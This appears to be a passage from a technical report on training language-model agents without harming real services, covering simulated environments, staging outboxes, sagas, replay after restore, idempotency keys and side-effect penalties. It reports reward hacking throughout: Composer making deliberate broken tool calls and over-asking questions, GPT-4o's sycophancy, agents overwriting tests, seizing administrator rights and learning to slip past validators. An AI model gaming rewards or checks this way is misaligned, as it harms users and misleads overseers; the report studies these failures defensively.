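Most of these agents improved, so skills learned on a substitute carry over, but the gain depends on the model and the task. After training on the rebuilt websites, the Qwen3 model did worse on the hardest tasks, falling from 11.63% to 6.98%. The Llama model did almost as well (24.09%) after training on existing collections of web data, though Chae and colleagues suspect that the collections overlapped with the test. They trained the models to copy successful episodes and left reinforcement learning to future work.

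The Qwen team's two results for imitated tools differ because the imitating model was given different instructions. Training helped only when those instructions described the service's hidden state and how the service should respond at each turn, including which errors to produce. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found, since a model that has to invent the state will often get it wrong.

The Qwen team also compared its simulated search engine with a live one. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained on the simulation reached 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for the agent trained on the live engine. The team had told the simulated engine to keep full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent using it learned to open more pages, while the other agent learned to open fewer. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of withholding answers as much as the benefit of simulation.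 A live engine with shortened summaries might also have taught the agent to open more pages.

Researchers disagree about how large the remaining gap is. Chae and colleagues argue that it is much smaller for websites than for robots, if the copy reproduces the site's functions faithfully. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still finds a substantial gap because synthetic environments contain factual errors, simplify the problems and offer too little variety. The scores in the table measure completed tasks or, on WideSearch, the accuracy of the facts the agent collected. They don't measure how often an agent made unwanted changes to the real service, which someone moving an agent from a copied refund desk to a live one would most need to know.

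### Cursor's training on its users

People are the hardest part of a service to copy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two problems. Simulated users can behave differently from real ones, for example in how much they reveal at once, and automatic scores can fail to match what real users count as success. Some developers avoid both problems by training on real users.

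*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model, Composer, on real users' sessions. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from these sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the model's edits.

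Composer found two exploits. In one, it learned to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task, because Cursor's software threw away examples with broken calls. The update rule from the beginning of this report shows why this worked. Suppose the baseline b is 0.6 and Composer has a 20% chance of earning a reward of 1 on a hard task. An honest attempt then contributes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 on average, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. A discarded example contributes 0, so broken calls become more common by comparison. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, each one now contributes 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which is worse than an average honest attempt.

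Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A question is sometimes the right response, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward, without which the rate of edits would have collapsed.

Users encountered both habits before Cursor corrected them, because the model being trained was also the one serving them. Some people with hard tasks will have received a broken tool call, and others will have been asked a question when they wanted an edit. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users were affected or for how long, and they don't describe any remedy for them. The harm was probably small, mostly lost time, but releasing a new checkpoint does not undo it.

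Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain where a simulated benchmark would record a higher score. They describe each attempted exploit as a kind of bug report. Their argument has some support, since simulated tasks can be exploited too. Cursor reports in *Composer 2.5* that training a later model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks led to unexpected reward hacking. But by the time a user complains, the exploit has already harmed them. The argument also assumes that users dislike the exploit. Customers who get refunds they aren't owed have no reason to complain, so a reward based on their satisfaction would teach the agent to refund everyone.

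### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI publicly released a model with a reward exploit that pleases users. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike Cursor's model, this one learned from the ratings before release. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

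OpenAI's updated ChatGPT model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model also supported delusions and destructive ideas. Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway because automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

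The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked, but some users may already have acted on the faulty version's advice. OpenAI describes changes to its tests and release process, but no step to reach the people who had received that advice. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million active users. Nobody has published how many of them talked to the faulty version or acted on its advice.

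### Choosing a substitute for the refund desk

A workable rule is to keep everything that has to stay consistent, such as balances and tickets, in a program that the developer runs. Recorded responses can serve for lookups that change nothing, and a language model can write what the people involved say. A test account is most useful for periodically checking that the copy still behaves like the provider. Training on real users is justified only if the reward depends on a human reaction that no substitute reproduces, and the developer can either reverse whatever the agent does to them or have a person approve it first.

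Suppose that the refund desk also asks a courier whether parcels arrived. The rule then gives these choices.

| Part of the desk | Substitute | What a reset restores | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket database | Self-hosted copy with invented customers | Every ticket | Odd requests that nobody thought to invent |
| Payment company | Self-hosted copy with delayed payments and idempotency keys, compared regularly with a test account | All refunds and balances | Recent changes to the company's rules |
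| Mailbox | Mail server in the sandbox that delivers nothing | Messages and the monthly allowance | Replies from real people |
| Parcel tracking | Recorded responses | Nothing to restore | Parcels outside the recording |
| Customers | Several language models, with each customer's facts taken from the database | The conversation | How real customers react to a refusal |

The last row is the only one that might justify training on live customers, because the shop may want the agent to learn how to refuse a claim without losing the customer. The cost of an exploit depends on how quickly somebody notices it. If the live desk handled 100 episodes an hour and the agent refunded everyone in 2% of them, a five-hour cycle like Cursor's would include 10 bad episodes, with 30 wrong refunds worth $1,200. Over four days, the time between the start of OpenAI's release and the start of its rollback, there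 would be 576 wrong refunds worth $23,040. The shop can avoid most of this by having an employee decide whether to send the decision and e-mail the agent drafts. The shop still learns how real customers respond, and the agent never gets access to the money.

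## Holding outward actions until they are checked, and compensating for those released

Staging an agent's actions means recording them and holding them until they have been checked. A shop does this when an employee approves each refund before the shop pays it, and software can do the same for any action that would leave the sandbox. Once an action has gone out, the shop can only compensate for it, for instance by reversing the refund.

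### The output commit problem

Engineers met this problem decades ago in systems that recover from crashes. A long-running program saves checkpoints, and after a crash it restarts from the latest one. Repeating a calculation does no harm, but if the program made a printer print or a cash machine pay out after that checkpoint, restarting doesn't undo it.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) classifies the main recovery methods and defines the "outside world" as all input and output devices that cannot roll back. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it has to be sure that it will never roll back to a state in which it had not yet sent that output. This requirement, called the output commit problem, delays every output until the system has saved enough information to guarantee recovery.

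One way to save enough is to log every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message. After a crash, the program replays the logged events in their original order and reaches the state it was in when it sent the output. This works only if the log includes every unpredictable event.

Training makes the requirement harder to meet. A crash-recovery system can establish when it has saved enough for an output to be safe to send. A developer looking for reward exploits can't be that certain, because a review weeks later may still show that an episode cheated. OpenAI found some of its agents' rewarded shortcuts only when it searched old logs after the July attack. The developer therefore has to choose a check and a waiting period, and accept that some bad actions will get past both.

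### How Cordon stages a whole task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that stages the work of agents in ordinary use. Their example is an agent investigating an outage. It reads application logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on the repair and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the summary may carry the secret into the message. A check on single tool calls can miss this, so Cordon checks the task as a whole:

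1. Cordon intercepts each tool call after the agent has chosen the tool and its inputs, but before the call takes effect, and assigns it to the task's transaction.
2. If the call changes local files, Cordon makes the change in shadow state, a private version of the workspace. Later steps in the task can read the change, but the real files stay as they were.
3. If the call would send something out, Cordon puts it in an outbox, together with its destination, its content and a unique key.
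4. Cordon records which earlier results each step used. In the example, these links lead from the logs to the summary and from the summary to the message.
5. A validator examines the local changes, the held actions, the links and the agent's permissions together.
6. If the task passes, Cordon commits it, moving the local changes into the real workspace and releasing the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also hold one action until a person approves it.

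The condition for committing a task T is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(L)

Cₜ stands for the constraints at time t, which are the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. E is the set of outward actions, and L is the set of local changes, which Chen and colleagues list separately as writes and deletes. Under the formula, Cordon may commit only if the task has passed validation, every outward action is still in the outbox and the local changes can still be undone. If one e-mail has already gone out, the second condition is false, and the check comes too late to stop that e-mail.

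Committing outward actions also takes longer than committing files, because Cordon can move all the local changes at once but cannot make several outside services act at the same instant. If it crashes halfway through the outbox, it resends a message that may already have gone only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it records the uncertain action for someone to investigate or compensate.

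### What the tests of Cordon measured

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which an agent would do something harmful by combining ordinary steps. In one, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. An unprotected agent committed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while adaptations of earlier defences, such as prompt filters, rules for single tools and sandbox policies, stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26.

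The comparison somewhat favours Cordon, whose own rules also define what counts as a violation in tests of this kind. The perfect score therefore shows that Cordon enforces those rules, but it is weaker evidence about harms that no rule describes. The 45 workflows cover five kinds of risk, with nine workflows each. Three of the five concern local writes and deletions, so the evidence about information leaving the machine comes from 18 workflows.

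Chen and colleagues measured a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds for Cordon in 15 trials with scripted failures. Rollback discards local changes, but Cordon can't recall a message or a payment.

When a person approved every risky action, staging raised mean task time, including the wait for approval, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Mean time fell to 23.6 seconds when the policy rejected risky actions, because those tasks ended early. Approving everything took 45 approvals for 45 tasks, so a training run of a million equally risky episodes would need a million approvals. Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on the ordinary tasks tested. The agent scored 87.5% on a subset of τ-bench without Cordon and 90.0% with it, and it solved every selected Terminal-Bench task either way.

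Chen and colleagues did not test Cordon in reinforcement learning. They kept the parameters of their model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fixed, so it could not learn from the validator's decisions. The prototype also copies the working folder for each command, and Chen and colleagues say heavy use across many machines would require different storage.

### Replies to actions that have not happened

An agent often needs the result of an action before it can continue. When the refund desk orders a payment, the payment company answers with a reference number or a refusal, and the agent needs that answer to write to the customer. Chen and colleagues list what each outbox entry records, including its destination and whether Cordon has released it, but they don't list a reply to the agent.

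The software can truthfully report that it has accepted the action for later processing. That is enough for an e-mail, since a mail server rarely reports more, but not when the next step depends on whether a payment succeeded.

The software could instead invent a result, such as "refund paid, reference 5512". The agent then copies the number into its e-mail to the customer. Before releasing the e-mail, the software has to replace the invented number with the real one wherever the agent used it, and links like Cordon's would help it find those places. If the real payment fails, the e-mail is false, and the episode has earned its reward for a refund that never took place.

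Ending the episode at the first held action avoids invented facts, but the agent never practises what comes afterwards. If half of the refund desk's tickets deserve a refund, an honest agent that works through three tickets in order would reach the third in only a quarter of episodes, when neither of the first two deserves one.

Reordering the task so that outward actions come last loses less. The agent can decide all three tickets, then submit its refund orders and draft e-mails together. The drafts leave a blank for the reference number, which the software fills in after the payment succeeds. This works for any task in which the agent can make its decisions before it learns the outcome of its actions, but not for a negotiation, where each message depends on the previous reply.

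When the task can't be reordered, a self-hosted copy of the service can supply the replies the agent needs. The software can then grade the contents of the outbox and delete them. If the outbox never releases anything, the shop loses no money, no matter what the validator misses. Releasing actions is worth the risk only when the agent trains on work that real people are waiting for.

### When the validator becomes a second grader

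If the software does release actions, the validator's decisions can affect the reward even if the designer didn't intend it. When the validator blocks a refund, the ticket stays open, and a grader that counts closed tickets gives a lower score. Suppose the baseline is 0.6, a blocked exploit scores 0 and an exploit that passes scores 1. Under the update rule, the blocked exploit contributes −0.6 and the passing one +0.4. Training therefore makes exploits that pass more common, and the validator blocks fewer actions. A drop in blocked actions can mean that the agent has stopped cheating or that it has learned to cheat in ways the validator allows.

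Fixed limits are easy to satisfy in this way. Suppose the validator holds any episode whose refunds exceed $100. It would stop an agent that refunds all three tickets for $120, but pass one that refunds two without checking and refuses the third, paying out $80. If all 200 bad episodes shift to this version, the shop pays out $16,000, and some of the 200 refused customers may have deserved refunds. Cordon's limit on deletions could fail similarly, because Cordon checks each task separately and an agent could spread its deletions over several tasks.

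Complicated strings or confident wrong answers can also fool a language model acting as validator, as they did the judging models in *Gaia2* and at Anthropic. The validator should therefore rely on records that the agent can't write to. On the refund desk, it can compare each refund with the original purchase and ignore the agent's explanation.

A validator can also change an agent's behaviour without any training. Li gave agents a guard that checked for an earlier attempt before letting the same request through again, and told them about the check. When a timed-out request was still in transit, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 12% of episodes without the guard and 3% with it. With the guard, it more often checked and tried again. The guard couldn't detect requests still in transit either, so the share of these episodes with a duplicate rose from 50% to 71%. An agent that trains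 behind an outbox might likewise come to rely on the validator and then do worse without it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

At least one check should stay out of the reward. The shop could hold each day's outbox overnight while an employee reviews a random sample of episodes. If the agent refunds everyone in 2% of episodes, a sample of 150 will include at least one of those episodes about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). When the employee finds one, the shop can hold all of that day's refunds until it has checked them. The agent learns nothing from the review as long as the result doesn't change any score. However, holding the outbox makes honest customers wait a day for their money.

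### Sagas and compensating actions

Some tasks take too long for an outbox, or need an earlier action to have really happened before the next one can start. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, faced a similar problem with long database transactions, which kept hold of data that shorter ones needed. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Either all the steps succeed, or the system runs compensating transactions to make up for those it has completed. If step j fails, the order is:

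T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Each T is a step, and each C is the action that compensates for it. The compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Each step takes effect as soon as it commits, unlike an action held in an outbox, so other people can see it and act on it before the saga finishes.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to groups of language-model agents. In its example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne: an outbound flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a return flight. If no return flight is available, the system can cancel the earlier bookings in reverse order. It stores the booking references, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the agents' working text, so it can still cancel a booking after the agent that made it no longer has those details.

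Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM only on planning problems, in which nobody booked or paid for anything. In one problem, about driving guests to a wedding, the models had to revise their plans after a traffic alert at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport after the alert, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what it has done can't compensate for it correctly, so the list of completed actions has to come from a log that the agent can't rewrite, such as the one SagaLLM keeps.

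Some evidence on how the pattern affects agents that carry out tasks comes from Kang and colleagues, who included a simplified version of SagaLLM's method in their tests on simulated customer service. It raised the average reward in seven of 18 combinations of model and task type, but the two largest models scored lower with it on all three task types. The simplified version may not represent SagaLLM well, and, as with POLAR, the reward doesn't measure how much harm the method prevented.

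### Why compensation falls short after an exploit

In Chang and Geng's example of a failed saga, compensating for the flight means cancelling it "with applicable fees", although they describe the result as a compensated return to the original state. If the airline keeps $150 and the railway keeps half of a $60 ticket, cancelling everything leaves the traveller $180 poorer with no trip. A designer therefore has to budget for compensation as well as for the actions. Waghmare and Sufi point out in *Can You Undo It?* that the existence of a refund or delete operation doesn't show that the consequences are limited.

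Cancellation deadlines are a bigger obstacle in training. A hotel may allow free cancellation only until the evening before arrival, and a payment company may stop a transfer only until it pays out. Sagas work well when the system notices a failure at once, because it can then compensate within seconds. Anthropic found the earliest of its three incidents after roughly three months, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, both longer than most cancellation periods.

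People may also act on a message before it is corrected. A customer who reads that the shop has accepted a claim may throw away the faulty product, and neither reversing the payment nor sending a correction brings it back. A training grader should still count an exploit that the agent later compensated for, as LIMBO's grader does with refunded duplicates. Otherwise, an agent can earn full reward by paying everyone first and reversing some of the payments before the episode ends.

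Like the sandbox that restores files only after an error, a saga reacts only to failed steps, so it misses exploits whose steps all succeed. For training, the designer has to connect compensation to the grader. When regrading identifies the 200 bad episodes, the software can look up their 600 refunds and start a reversal for each, but only if it saved the amount, recipient, reference number and cancellation deadline when it made each payment.

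### Restored agents can repeat their actions

Staging and compensation both depend on an accurate record of what the agent has done, and restoring an agent can make that record inaccurate. Training software may restore an agent in the middle of an episode after a machine fails, or start several attempts from one saved state. The restored agent has no memory of anything it did after the state was saved.

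*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to a man called Bob. The agent creates a unique reference, which the bank uses to recognise repeated requests, and the bank makes the payment. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply from the service crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again. Because it creates a different reference this time, the bank treats the request as new. Bob receives $1,000, and both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

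An ordinary program would have sent the same request again. Language models often don't, even at a temperature of zero, because small rounding differences in graphics processors can change the text they produce. The recovery methods that Elnozahy and colleagues describe would therefore have to log the model's text and replay it, rather than ask the model to write the request again.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code, a programming agent, with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. None of the 12 widely used agent frameworks they examined guarantees that an action happens exactly once. Users of these frameworks had reported e-mails sent again after a second run and retries that charged customers repeatedly.

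A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In the paper's example, a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, which it uses. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to the point just after it received the approval and directs it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse. A designer who saves an environment after an approval arrives creates the same risk, since every episode started from that snapshot begins with the same approval.

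Zheng and colleagues propose logging each irreversible action outside the agent. After the agent is restored, software compares any new request with the log. If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, the software returns the recorded reply without repeating the action. If it differs, for example in the recipient, the software blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task. If it reuses a spent permission, the software warns the agent first. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a system called Crab also gives restored agents stored replies so they don't repeat completed actions.

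A recorded reply has an advantage over an invented one because it reports something that really happened. But in the proposed system, a language model would decide whether two requests have the same purpose. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could judge wrongly or that an agent could deliberately mislead it. They had not built or tested the system when they published the proposal.

### Request keys that survive a restore

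If the service accepts idempotency keys, the designer can avoid this judgment, but keys can fail if the agent omits or changes them. In Li's study of 25,930 episodes, when keys were available for every action, agents retried 432 delayed requests with the original key and created no duplicates. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of them created a duplicate. Twice an agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both times the action happened twice.

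The training software should therefore create the keys. On the refund desk, it can build each key from the ticket number and the type of action, so a restored agent that orders the refund again sends the same key whatever text it writes. A legitimate second refund for that ticket then needs a new key, created deliberately, which a person can approve.

Waiting and then checking whether an action happened is a weaker substitute for attaching keys. When delayed requests always arrived after 90 seconds, Li's software waited two minutes before checking, and every action happened exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour lowered that share to 84%, and the average episode took 49.9 simulated minutes. Software that attached keys reached 94%, with episodes averaging 1.5 minutes.

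Many programs resend a request after a timeout without telling the agent. Under a policy that imitated these automatic retries, the share of episodes that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The designer should turn off automatic retries for any action that changes something and doesn't carry an idempotency key.

Keys protect only against repetition. An agent that refunds everyone sends each wrong refund once, with a perfectly valid key.

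### Held, reversed and lost refunds

The refund desk's 200 bad episodes, with their 600 wrong refunds and 600 e-mails, show what each method saves. The following figures are assumptions:

- The validator stops 80% of the wrong refunds and their e-mails at the end of the episode.
- When the shop notices the exploit, the payment company can still cancel a quarter of the released refunds, for a fee of $1 each.
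- A third of the customers who have been paid return the money when the shop asks.

The last column shows the same outbox after training has taught the agent to satisfy the validator, which now stops only 20%.

| | No outbox | Outbox, validator stops 80% | Outbox, validator stops 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds held and never paid | 0 | 480 | 120 |
| Wrong refunds released | 600 | 120 | 480 |
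| Cancelled before payout | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Returned by customers | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Lost | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Money lost, including fees | $12,150 | $2,430 | $9,720 |
| Wrong e-mails delivered | 600 | 120 | 480 |

Compensation recovers half of the released refunds in every column, so the columns differ because the outbox held different numbers of refunds. Compensation also creates new problems for customers. In the middle column, 30 customers received an e-mail announcing a refund that the shop then cancelled, and each needs another e-mail explaining why.

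The outbox also delays honest work. The other 9,800 episodes handle 29,400 tickets. If half of the tickets deserve a refund, the desk orders 14,700 valid refunds. A validator that wrongly holds 2% of these delays 294 refunds. An employee then has to review 774 held refunds, including the 480 wrong ones, which takes about 39 hours at three minutes each. A more lenient validator would save time by holding fewer valid refunds, but it would probably also release more wrong ones.

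Crashes can cost the shop more than its remaining losses from the exploit. Suppose that 1% of the honest episodes, or 98, crash after ordering their refunds and restart from a checkpoint taken before the first payment. Together, they have ordered 147 refunds on average. If the restored agents pay all of them again, as happened in Zheng and colleagues' tests, the shop pays out another $5,880, more than twice the $2,430 it loses to the exploit when the validator works well. With an outbox, a crash during the episode causes no repeat payments because the shop hasn't paid anything yet. A crash while the software is releasing the outbox could still repeat a payment, so each order needs its own key.

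## Training the agent to avoid lasting side effects

Sandboxes, copies and outboxes limit the effects of harmful actions. Developers can also try to make the agent less likely to attempt them, either by reducing the reward when an action has lasting effects or by removing tasks in which such actions increase the reward. Both methods change the model's parameters, so the benefit carries over to every system where the model is used, including those nobody thought to isolate.

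### Relative reachability

An agent that has to cross a room should walk around a vase, even if the shortest path goes through it, but an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use these two errands to show why a ban on irreversible actions is too blunt. They subtract a penalty instead:

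total reward = R − β · d(s, s*)

Here s is the state after the agent's action, s* is a baseline state, d measures how far s falls short of s*, and β weights the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

Their measure, relative reachability, counts what the agent can no longer bring about:

d(s, s*) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(ρ(s*, x) − ρ(s, x), 0)

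N is the number of possible states, and ρ(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't. A variant gives ρ lower values for longer routes. Suppose the refund desk holds three tickets, with no saved copies, and the agent can permanently delete each one. Each ticket is either there or gone, which makes eight states, all reachable at the start. Deleting one ticket makes four states unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Deleting all three makes seven unreachable, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases. An agent that had deleted one ticket would then face no further penalty for deleting the others.

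The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own, as these tests with relative reachability show.

| Baseline state | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The start of the episode | Took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt, so that a customer couldn't eat it |
| The present, if the agent had never acted | Earned its reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break (in the variant with route lengths) |
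| The present, if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither |

If an agent on a live refund desk were penalized for changes from the start of the episode, it would have a reason to stop customers from opening tickets. Penalizing it instead for differences from a world in which it never acted might lead it to pay a valid refund, collect its reward and then reverse the payment.

Krakovna and colleagues ran these tests in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares. They acknowledge that the exact calculation, which covers every pair of states, isn't tractable in anything more complex. They chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. A developer whose grader misses an exploit has no such score for choosing β.

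The penalty can discourage by-products, such as a file deleted during a task, but it doesn't separate reward exploits from valid work. The refund desk's faulty grader gives the same credit for a wrong refund as for a valid one, and the two are equally hard to reverse, so any β small enough to allow valid refunds also allows wrong ones.

### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli generalised the idea in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Instead of counting reachable states, they ask how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, restate the formula as:

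R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for an auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, a₀ is doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the agent could collect 10 for some goal by waiting but only 6 after deleting a ticket, the penalty is 0.4λ. The penalty uses the absolute value of the change, so gaining ability is penalized as much as losing it. An agent that gave itself administrator rights to change a timestamp, as one did at OpenAI, would be penalized even if it had destroyed nothing.

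The designer doesn't have to choose the auxiliary goals well. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), randomly generated ones also produced cautious but effective behaviour. Those tests also took place in gridworlds, and on a real computer nobody can calculate Qᵢ exactly.

### Leave No Trace

Another proposal has the agent learn to clean up after itself. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies in alternation. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy earns reward for getting back to the starting state. Before the forward policy takes an action, the software looks up the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. The action goes ahead only if:

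Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability that the reset will work. When the estimate is too low, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy keeps failing, a person resets the environment by hand.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a gridworld and on simulated robots. In the gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated robot pushing a puck needed half as many manual resets to reach the same reward as with ordinary training, and a running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many. Some manual resets remained, because early in training the reset policy's estimates of which states it can return from can be wrong.

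That early misjudgment is tolerable for a simulated puck. An agent that issues refunds would have to lose some payments to learn which ones it can recover. The method also requires that actions can be undone, and the agent can't undo a delivered e-mail at any stage of training.

### What researchers have tried on language-model agents

By late 2026 researchers had adapted these ideas to language models, but apparently had not trained a language-model agent with the original formulas. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, observe that most work on these agents' side effects has been done at evaluation time. The closest relative of learned resets is probably POLAR, which looks for a way to undo each action before it is taken, but people supply its list of reversals.

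Overman and Bayati apply attainable utility preservation when the agent acts, with no change to its training. They replace the Q-values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalise an action by how far those scores differ from the scores for a safe default. After each action a controller adjusts the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The loss ℓₜ is 1 if the action turned out to be a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate, and η is the step size. With α at 1%, one violation raises λ as much as 99 safe actions lower it. The long-run violation rate then provably settles at or below α, as long as a large enough λ makes the agent fall back on a safe default. On a modified version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, weaker overseers kept the violation rates of a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target. The guarantee covers only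 the average rate of observed violations. On the refund desk, a 1% target would still allow about 300 wrong refunds in 30,000 decisions, plus any that nobody noticed.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty to the training reward. A fixed rule checks each action and subtracts an amount if the action is on its list, such as a command that deletes a database. Each attempt is scored relative to the average for attempts at the same task, so the agent can learn from the penalty even when every attempt fails. For example, suppose four attempts fail and one of them also deletes a directory it should have left alone. If only the result counts, all four score 0, the average is 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. With a penalty of 0.4, the average becomes −0.1, so the destructive attempt contributes −0.3 and each of the others +0.1.

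An attempt that did nothing would also contribute +0.1. When Li and Shi trained with the penalty and no reward for success, task success fell to zero in every run. With both the penalty and the success reward, a small model (Qwen3-4B) working in a real command line went from 3.71 harmful actions per episode to 0.66. It hadn't just stopped working, because it also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4. But it solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty would reduce a competent agent's success. The model also still took about two harmful actions in every three episodes, counting only those that the rule recognised.

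A penalty also seems to need examples of the right behaviour alongside it. In Li and Shi's other tests, the results became reliable only when they also rewarded the compliant action and added a few scripted demonstrations. Kovalenko and Redchych used supervised training on examples in which the agent proposes a deletion or an e-mail and waits for the user to confirm. Also training against wrong actions did not further improve results on unfamiliar tasks. The caution carried over only partly to new tools, because a model that never sees a label for what a tool does learns to link caution to the tool's name. An agent that has learned to ask before using "refund" may not ask before using "issue credit". Adding such labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

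### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Removing the reason for an exploit avoids much of this tuning. Impossible tasks are the clearest reason to remove, because training on them reinforces only cheating. Suppose one of 100 attempts at an impossible task cheats and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The baseline is the mean reward, 0.01, so the cheat has an advantage of 0.99 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.01. On a task that honest attempts solve 60% of the time, a cheat has an advantage of only about 0.4, the same as each honest success.

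The ExploitGym evaluation didn't train the model, but it shows how strongly impossible tasks draw agents away from the intended route. On average, each of the 198 tasks that were never solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as any other task. Some of those tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents joined the board more often when it let them reason for longer, and the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate.

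OpenAI's training runs accidentally included impossible tasks, such as the spreadsheet task of May 8. OpenAI tries to repair these tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to guarantee that every task is solvable at the scale of its runs. Under the update rule, impossible tasks should increase out-of-bounds probing, and OpenAI found such an increase in its training logs. The agent's growing ability to find weaknesses could also explain the increase, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison run without the broken tasks.

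*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports similar evidence from a small experiment. A small model learned to overwrite the tests that graded its code, and adding easier problems to the training could reduce this behavior.

### Anthropic's environment freeze

Anthropic tried to remove faulty tasks on a large scale in 2026. By spring it was producing training environments faster than its reviewers could vet them. It had also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning in training, which it avoids because this might teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the underlying software, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could be used in another run.

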